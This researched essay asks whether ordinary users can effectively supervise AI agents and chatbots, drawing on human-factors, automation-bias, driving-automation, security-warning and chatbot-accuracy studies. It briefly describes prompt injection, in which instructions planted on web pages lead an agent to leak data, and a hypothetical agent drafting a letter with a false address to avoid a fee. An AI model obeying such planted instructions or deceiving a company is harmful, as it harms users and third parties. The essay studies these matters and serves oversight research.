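# Can ordinary users supervise AI, and what makes public oversight work?

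## What would it mean for an ordinary user to supervise AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and can intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Psychologists and engineers have long studied this kind of work in cockpits and control rooms, where trained staff monitor automatic equipment. With consumer AI, a version of this work falls to lay users, who have no expertise in AI and often none in the task it performs. The stakes are higher with AI agents because they use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, instead of only answering a question. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether lay users can do this work, partly because they define it differently.

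A florist who is moving house wants to end her home internet contract. She has no legal training and has never written code. She gives an agent access to her mailbox and her account with the internet company, and tells it to cancel. Three approval prompts (requests for permission before the agent acts) arrive on her phone. The first is to run a short script that searches her mailbox for the contract, the second is to submit the company's cancellation form, and the third is to accept an early termination fee of €180. A clause on page six of the contract waives the fee for customers who move out of the company's network area, as she is doing. The agent has missed the clause, and nothing on her screen shows that it exists.

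### Users, overseers, affected people and citizens

As the user, the florist sets the goal and answers the prompts. In the research literature, the overseer is usually somebody else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as domain experts or people trained to detect AI failures. A framework by Gaube and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), adds that an organisation has to designate these people, train them and build the role into its structure. If the internet company uses AI to process cancellations, its overseer might be an employee who watches that system's decisions and can reverse them.

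Researchers distinguish this employee from whoever operates the system, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) does explicitly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues give the example of a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot. The patient is a user, while the oversight might come from trained staff in a control room who could step into the conversation.

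The florist's brother, who is staying in the old flat until June and works from home there, is a person affected by the decision, though he gave no instruction and saw no prompt. The florist would also be an affected person if the internet company's own software refused her request for a refund. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers automated decisions of this sort, which have legal effects for individuals or otherwise affect them significantly. An affected person usually gets involved late, by contesting a result and asking for a human to review it.

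Citizens can supervise AI without using it, through votes, complaints and campaigns, and through the regulators, courts, legislatures, journalists and independent auditors that check companies and governments on their behalf. Together these make up public oversight. It requires judgement about rules and institutions more than about individual outputs, so evidence about one role transfers poorly to another. The florist may be bad at spotting a missed clause and still have a sound view on whether agents should be allowed to accept fees.

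### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give causal definitions of two common terms for a person's role in an automated process. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its result without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process runs to its result by default but she can stop or change it. They note that the line between the two falls between levels 5 and 6 on an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the florist misses the request because her phone is packed in a box, her contract ends under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

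She is in the loop for the three steps that need her approval, and on the loop for everything the agent does between them, which she could watch and interrupt. She could also read the agent's log the next morning, which might improve the next task but would come too late for this one. Or she could set a limit beforehand, such as "never accept a fee". Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and think it may remain workable where agents act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to follow live. But she would have to guess what might go wrong.

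Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and able to step in, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision as a formality does not qualify. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly criticise systems in which a human ticks a box but the designers never meant her judgement to count, calling the result a "veneer of human oversight".

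Taken strictly, Baum and Laux's definition would exclude lay users because they haven't been systematically prepared for the role. That seems too hasty, since *Secure human oversight of AI* allows that any human with the necessary skills could serve, and some people may pick up enough skill without a course. Under the looser definition, monitoring with the power to intervene in order to reduce harm, whether users supervise well is an empirical question.

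Baum and Laux have a second worry, which is harder to dismiss. Someone who must act for a process to run is part of that process, and may lack the distance to judge it. In an organisation, they would add a second, independent overseer at another level. The florist at home has no colleague to do this, only whatever monitoring the AI company does.

### The claim and where it comes from

Optimists have a good case that laypeople can oversee AI in many fields and keep their autonomy while doing so. A user can supervise a machine without knowing how it works, just as a driver can use a speedometer without understanding fuel injection. She also knows better than any specialist what she wants from the task. So an attentive user of ordinary education should be able to catch the errors that would hurt her in legal, medical, financial or technical matters, if the agent pauses at the steps that matter,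 describes them in plain words and accepts a refusal. She keeps her autonomy because she makes the final decisions.

The claim that an ordinary user can supervise AI combines two claims, one about competence and one about autonomy, and either can be false on its own. A user might catch every error but have no time left for anything else, or she might feel fully in charge while catching no errors.

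The claim comes partly from European policy. In April 2019 a group of experts presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The group wrote that AI should empower people and let them make informed decisions, and that it should be properly overseen, with humans in the loop, on the loop or "in command" (deciding whether and when to use a system at all). The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still uses these three terms to explain human involvement.

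The guidelines place the user's agency and the oversight of the machine under one heading, but they do not state that the person who makes informed decisions also keeps the system in check. The expert group's summary leaves open who performs the oversight, and the checklist the group issued in July 2020 is for developers and organisations that deploy AI. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar that Langer and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act also places no oversight duty on private end-users.

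Companies have been less careful. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which announced an agent that browses the web and uses software for customers, told them "you're always in control". The reasons it gave were that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. An on-screen narration shows what the agent is doing. Some tasks, such as sending email, need the user's active supervision, and OpenAI trained the agent to refuse others, such as bank transfers. OpenAI has since marked the post as outdated, but it is still a clear example of the promise of user control.

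It also shows how much the promise requires of the user. OpenAI counted her confirmation among its defences against prompt injection, an attack in which a third party plants instructions on a web page, possibly in invisible parts of it, to make the agent leak data or do damage. OpenAI also trained the agent to resist such attacks and monitored for them. But it still asked customers to weigh the risks themselves and to switch off connections to their other apps when a task did not need them. A florist whose mailbox is full of customers' addresses would therefore be making a security decision when she chose whether to leave it connected.

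### Four conditions for effective oversight

Most of the controls that OpenAI listed are ways to stop or redirect the agent. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs much more. They take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and argue that an overseer can do this reliably if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that averts the risk (causal power). She must know that the risk exists and which action averts it (epistemic access). She must be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and she must want to (fitting intentions).

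Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. If the cancellation form by itself commits the customer to the fee before the third prompt appears, the florist's refusal at that prompt changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-option and give a broken stop button as an example. Unattractive options still count. If she can refuse and spend an hour on hold with the internet company instead, she has causal power, even if few people would use it.

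A user has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what each intervention would lead to. In the first version of the case, the florist lacks this knowledge. She is attentive, free to say no and wants a good result, but she reads the prompt twice and still pays €180 that she does not owe. She has the same problem with the mailbox script, because she cannot tell whether it looks for one document or copies every message.

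Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as she knows enough for her purposes. They deliberately leave "enough" vague because it differs from one setting to the next. Much of the dispute about lay users is over how little knowledge can be enough. The paper offers limited support to optimists. Its definition leaves out competence, but Sterz and colleagues expect an overseer without the necessary competence to be ineffective in most cases.

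Self-control means that a person can choose any course of action open to her and follow through on it. Exhaustion and tedium both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Suppose the agent sends the florist thirty prompts over an evening, most of them trivial. She has resolved to read any that mention money, but at the twenty-sixth she is tired and presses "yes" before she has taken in the amount.

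To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce risk and to give proper weight to other people's interests. Suppose the agent finds the waiver clause, discovers that the florist's new address does not qualify, and drafts a letter that gives a false one. The user fully understands the letter and approves it because it saves her money. Or she remembers that her brother needs the connection until June and cancels anyway. Sterz and colleagues discuss a comparable conflict in hiring, where a manager who must check an AI system for unfairness also has to deliver the strongest candidates. A private user nearly always faces this kind of conflict, because the system she supervises is working for her own benefit.

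Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the same florist may be good enough at supervising a grocery order. Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a person who lacks any one of them is not morally responsible for managing the risk in question. On that view, the florist is not morally responsible for the missed clause, even though she pressed the button. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account as a guide to legal responsibility, and the internet company may well make her pay the fee. An approval prompt can therefore leave a user paying for an error she had no means of preventing.

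### Self-discipline as part of oversight

Self-control in this sense concerns the moment of decision. Over weeks and months, it depends on self-discipline, a user's ability to keep to her own considered rules about when to use AI, when to check it and when to work without it. Sterz and colleagues connect self-discipline to oversight through conscientiousness, a character trait they think helps people control themselves, keep track of the situation and maintain the right intentions. If oversight requires self-control, then a user's private habits are also part of how AI is kept safe.

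Professionals get much of their support from their employers, who can vary the work, limit the hours and make staff account for what they let through. Sterz and colleagues list job design and accountability among the influences on effective oversight. The florist has no shift rota and reports to nobody, so she or the product's designers must supply whatever structure her supervision has. If a task is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive, the problem is the task, and advice to try harder will not fix it.

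### Why oversight and autonomy can pull apart

Autonomy is the capacity to run one's life by one's own values and judgement. Domain autonomy is the capacity to act on one's own skill and values within a particular field, such as writing or managing one's health. Autonomy depends on information. *What we informationally owe each other*, a chapter on algorithmic systems, treats access to information as integral to respecting a person's autonomy. By that standard, the florist's consent to the fee is only weakly autonomous.

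Sterz and colleagues mention autonomy as another goal that oversight could serve, and at first sight they find no inherent conflict between autonomy and reducing risk. That is plausible for a paid overseer, because checking is the job. But a private user uses an agent to avoid a chore, and every check leaves her with part of it. If the agent sends thirty prompts and each needs a minute of proper attention, the florist spends half an hour supervising a cancellation that she might have finished by telephone in twenty minutes. She used the agent so that she could spend the evening as she likes, and supervising it has taken away some of that freedom.

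Constant delegation creates a different problem. Choosing to delegate can itself be an exercise of autonomy, and people hand their tax returns to accountants without becoming less free. But a client can usually get a second opinion on an accountant's work, whereas a user who learns about her contract only from the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with, so her approval does not test the agent's reading. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements a person could have reached independently from those she could form only through the system, and they warn that the second kind of dependence erodes the independence that effective oversight requires. Whether people also lose skills they once had is a separate, empirical question. A florist who has never read a contract has little skill in judging one to lose, but she will not acquire any if the agent handles every contract from now on.

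So the user has to choose which steps to check closely, and to choose well she needs some idea of where errors are likely. The company also partly decides how much she checks. OpenAI told customers in 2025 that it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required from them, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. Each prompt a company removes saves the florist time, but it also moves a decision from her to the company.

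## Why do people miss errors in machines that usually work?

Users who cannot check everything a machine does will check least where it has seldom been wrong. This is sensible, but it lets rare errors through. Since the Second World War, psychologists have found several reasons why capable, well-meaning people miss a machine's mistakes, and one of them applies even to people who never get tired or careless.

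### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Vigilance is the capacity to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked air force recruits to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in small steps, and to report each time it jumped twice the usual distance. Although they knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, the recruits missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

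Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose an explanation besides boredom. They theorize that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a light workload, so someone who has had little to do for an hour has less attention to draw on when something goes wrong. If they are right, reducing a supervisor's workload can make her worse at catching errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The classic case is an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 33% of these when the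 system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy enough to see. The busy volunteers were attending to their other tasks and had little reason to check a system that behaved consistently.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when the machine gives no alert and the person does nothing, and errors of commission, when the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight with instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, its users responded 59%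 of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When its advice contradicted the instruments, they followed it about 65% of the time. The students with the aid had stopped looking at the instruments, which gave them the same information as the other students.

Experts are prone to these errors too. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional airline pilots shut down an engine after a false message that it was on fire, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, that practice does not cure complacency, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training can help somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some engineering students experience a diagnostic aid's failures before the test, and those students then checked its advice more thoroughly,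 though still not completely.

### The ironies of automation

These laboratory results fit a broader argument about work. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include stepping in when the automatic system fails.

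Operators who have to take over when an automated system fails are badly placed to do so. Their manual skills have faded from lack of use, yet they need more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, whereas an operator who only monitors the process and must act within seconds has to rely on minimal information.

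Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. But someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers of approval prompts for AI agents face much the same difficulty.

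Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. He cannot repeat the computer's calculations in real time, so at most he can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If his judgement was inadequate to begin with, she thought, he has "an impossible task".

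That is too strong as a general rule. Mackworth's recruits still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps in their second hour, a rate too low for a nuclear plant but good enough for sorting holiday photographs. People can also often check a result without repeating the work. The florist, for example, can call the internet company to confirm that her contract has ended. Bainbridge suggested remedies, including systems that fail obviously and a period of manual control in each shift. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her list three decades later and found that the ironies remained, even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

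### How a better machine can lower the catch rate

A more disciplined overseer might overcome the weaknesses described so far, but signal detection theory shows that part of the problem would remain.

Suppose the florist's agent processes her suppliers' invoices and she looks over each result before accepting it. Wrong results tend to look odd to her, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The theory represents this with two overlapping bell curves, one for how suspicious the correct outputs look and one for how suspicious the wrong ones look. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′. One can calculate it from her catch rate (the share of errors she detects and stops) and her false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects):

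d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. An overseer who catches 77% of errors and rejects 23% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.5.

She also needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which she rejects the output. The best threshold depends on p, the share of outputs that are wrong, and on what her two kinds of mistake cost. She should reject an output when its appearance is more than β times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one, where

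β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Measured from the peak of the curve for correct outputs, that puts the threshold at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

Suppose her d′ is 1.5 and a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of outputs are wrong, β is 9/20, or 0.45, and the threshold is 0.22. She rejects anything that seems even slightly odd, so she catches about 90% of errors but also rejects about 41% of correct outputs. If the company then improves the agent until only 1% of outputs are wrong, β rises to 99/20, or 4.95, and the threshold rises to 1.82. Her false alarm rate drops to about 3.5%, but she catches only about 38% of the errors, even though she is as able and diligent as before and is still making the best choice available.

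| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs rejected per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 41% | 10.0 | 372 |
| 5% | 78% | 24% | 10.8 | 225 |
| 1% | 38% | 3.5% | 6.2 | 34 |

A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that more errors are getting through. She misses fewer errors with the 1% machine than with the 10% machine because it makes fewer. But halving the error rate from 10% to 5% slightly increases the number she misses, because her checking gets worse a little faster than the machine improves.

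She could keep her old threshold and miss only one error in 1,000 outputs, but she would then reject about 410 correct ones. If a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, she would lose about 430 units in total, against 159 with the relaxed threshold. If nobody checked the 1% machine, she would lose 200. At best, then, checking saves her only about 41 units per 1,000 outputs, compared with more than 1,400 for the 10% machine. If the time she spends checking is worth more than 41 units, she should stop.

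The calculation assumes that she knows how often the machine is wrong and that her sensitivity stays fixed. If she believes it errs once in 1,000 outputs when it actually errs once in 100, her catch rate falls to about 3%, so a company that overstates its product's reliability weakens its customers' supervision. Her sensitivity may also fall if engineers remove the glaring errors first and leave subtler ones. If her d′ drops to 1 as a result, she catches about 14% of errors even if she knows the error rate. Fading vigilance would reduce these figures further.

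People shift their threshold in the direction the theory predicts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to a change of threshold, with no loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to correct this shift failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the volunteers kept their better threshold for a while after targets became rare again.

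### Drivers who supervise their cars

Partly automated cars are a test of these ideas with ordinary users. In what engineers call a Level 2 system, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers have a licence but usually no training in the system, and they have a strong motive to supervise it well because their own safety depends on it. More than half of new models on sale in 2023 offered such a system, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund (IIHS, 2024).

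IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. A later month-long study of the same system, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, found that drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it.

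Reminders to pay attention changed drivers' behaviour, but not always as intended. Fourteen people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). That is roughly one warning every three miles. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which generally stopped the warnings from escalating. Over the month they responded faster and learned how long they could look away, so a quick response did not necessarily mean they were paying attention.

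Inattention to a system that usually works can be fatal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*ODI Resume*, 2024). It set aside about half of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not relevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

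NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Fortune (2022) reported at an earlier stage of the investigation that many drivers had kept their hands on the wheel, so they were following Tesla's rule without paying the attention that rule was meant to ensure.

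These figures don't show what share of hazards drivers caught, because nobody counted the ones they noticed in time. They do show that the failures often came from inattention and seldom from a lack of time to react. NHTSA put much of the blame on design. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its lane-keeping if the driver corrected it, which could discourage drivers from intervening. Its name also suggested that the driver was not in control. In signal detection terms, the name could lead drivers to underestimate how often the system would fail.

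Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Other manufacturers' safeguards were also weak. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the first 14 systems on their safeguards against misuse, and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

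Cameras that track a driver's eyes should detect distraction better than sensors in the steering wheel, but they can get it wrong too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars drove hands-free into stationary vehicles. In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the five seconds before impact, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that each glance was too short for him to recognise the hazard but long enough to reset the car's distraction timer. Moments earlier, a driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid the same stationary car.

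In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system classified the driver as looking through the windscreen. She was probably looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated the position in a similar car, the system made the same mistake. She was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so automation was only part of the cause.

Partial automation could still be worthwhile if it prevented more crashes than it caused. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, the company's partial automation system, had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, while those with only emergency braking, collision warning and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Headlights probably explain much of the gap, because the cars with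 ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest in the dark. The gap was also just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have had ProPILOT Assist switched on.

IIHS therefore calls partial automation a convenience feature. The evidence is limited because the cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and the researchers could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. Newer systems may do better. In the Rogues, collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which monitor the human's driving and step in when needed, were associated with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Adding partial automation, which the driver has to supervise, brought no clear further benefit in the same cars.

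In 2026 the dispute continued over Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which handles traffic signals and lane changes but still requires a fully attentive driver. In March NHTSA stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars over concerns that FSD might fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. It was already investigating more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that NBC News had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA had also questioned a function that might encourage drowsy drivers, who are the least able to supervise FSD, to switch it on.

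In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, although a system being engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. Tesla maintains that FSD is far safer than human driving. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. Even if the claim is true, drivers could still be poor supervisors, because total harm depends on both how often the system fails and how often someone catches the failure.

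### Security warnings and phone permissions

A driver may get no warning of a hazard and has to notice it herself. Browsers and phones interrupt the user, so she doesn't have to keep watch, but she still has to take the warning seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome and found that most users turned back when warned of malicious software or a fake site built to steal passwords. They went ahead in about a tenth of cases in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. Many security experts had assumed that hardly anyone heeded such warnings.

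Certificate warnings were less effective. A browser shows one when it cannot verify a site's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection but usually means that the site's owner has made a technical mistake. Cormac Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that nearly all the certificate warnings people see are false alarms, so ignoring them is a rational use of time. Users continued past 70% of these warnings in Chrome but only a third in Firefox, so the low rate of real danger cannot fully explain why people ignore them. Firefox required more clicks to proceed, and it saved exceptions so that people did not see the same warning again.

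Google later redesigned the Chrome warning, making the safe choice a prominent button and moving the risky one behind a further click (Felt et al., 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). Nearly 30% more users stayed safe. The team also wanted users to understand the threat, but said it had failed at this. The new warning worked because the recommended choice was easy to see and easy to take, so users didn't have to judge the danger themselves. This made them safer, but it is weak evidence that they can supervise software when nobody has worked out the right answer in advance.

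Phone permissions usually come without a recommendation, since the right answer depends on what the user wants to share. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of users paid attention to the list and that only 3% of the 308 people in an online survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. People did have preferences, though. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) recorded what the apps on 36 people's phones did over a week, then asked the owners about particular cases. At least 80% would have blocked something, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

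Android later began asking for permission when an app first needed access, which gives the user some context but also produces more prompts. In a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues (2018), people heeded permission warnings less and less as they saw them repeatedly while installing apps. The decline was much smaller when the warnings changed their appearance each time.

Another approach is to ask users less often. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) followed 131 phone users and built software that learned from their earlier decisions. It granted or refused most requests for them and asked them only about the doubtful ones. The software predicted their choices correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as the system that asks once and remembers the answer. Users would see fewer prompts, but the software would be another usually reliable machine whose errors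 they might miss.

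## How well do users catch the mistakes of chatbots and agents?

A browser warning alerts users to a possible problem, but a chatbot usually gives no such signal. Its false answers are as fluent as its true ones, so users have to become suspicious on their own. Users who direct an agent may also have to judge a command they have never seen before, or finished work they did not watch it produce. To measure how well people catch mistakes, researchers can run a planted-error test, in which they insert known errors into a machine's output and count how many the overseer catches.

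### False answers from chatbots

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice over time that a chatbot is unreliable. Volunteers answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When volunteers learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along 67% of the time with a chatbot that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. When they weren't told the right answers, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right was no more persuasive, at 38%.

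The volunteers' trust started high and fell only when they saw proof of mistakes. The test was hard because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people get right only about half the time and told the volunteers not to look anything up. At home a user can search the web, but she needs a reason to, and many errors never produce the feedback that helped these volunteers. For example, the florist's next bill will show the fee but not the clause that would have waived it.

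Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of deferring to AI answers "cognitive surrender". Their experiments covered 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials. According to Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20% of the time. They could distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, which means they caught about 20% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejected about 7% of the correct ones.

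Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but a faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy in every condition. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. Those who enjoy thinking hard, or who are good at unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting them. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking were the hardest to mislead.

Deferring to a chatbot can still improve users' decisions if it is right more often than they are. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI analysis of the problem. Some said they had simply treated the analysis as an expert source. Accuracy improved because the advice was good on balance, so the improvement doesn't show that participants could tell when it was bad.

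Links to sources give users a starting point for checking an answer, but users may still believe false claims. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, participants valued links to authoritative health websites, yet two deliberately false ChatGPT statements about symptoms remained widely believed. Experts can also be misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a chatbot's help. When they judged that a cited source supported the chatbot's answer, they became more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, up from 34%) but much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, down from 92%). A reader who checks only that a source is genuine and relevant will miss a wrong conclusion drawn from it.

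### Medical advice from a chatbot

The most thorough test of lay users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or signs of pneumonia. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

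When the chatbots were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These users were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

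The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they were given the whole scenario. This was partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never supplied more.

Then many users failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot gave it to them. A typical conversation contained about two possible conditions, and 34% of all the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. This result bears most directly on oversight, because the users had both the correct answer and a wrong one, and most knew too little medicine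 to choose between them.

Some of the users' difficulties would have troubled anyone. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. They couldn't see each other's conversations, so they couldn't know how unstable the advice was. Some users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. This check requires no medical training, though it could be dangerous in an emergency.

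Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, now old models. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they lacked a real patient's fear and physical sense of the symptoms. Better models might ask more of the right questions and give clearer answers, but a better score in a test without people would not show whether they help real users more. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people found hard.

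Follow-ups in 2026 have mostly tested newer software without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in the test. For example, in cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital at once. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested other recent models in response and argued that part of the failure came from the artificial format, which forced models to choose among fixed options. The true error rate is therefore uncertain, but users of such tools still have serious errors to catch.

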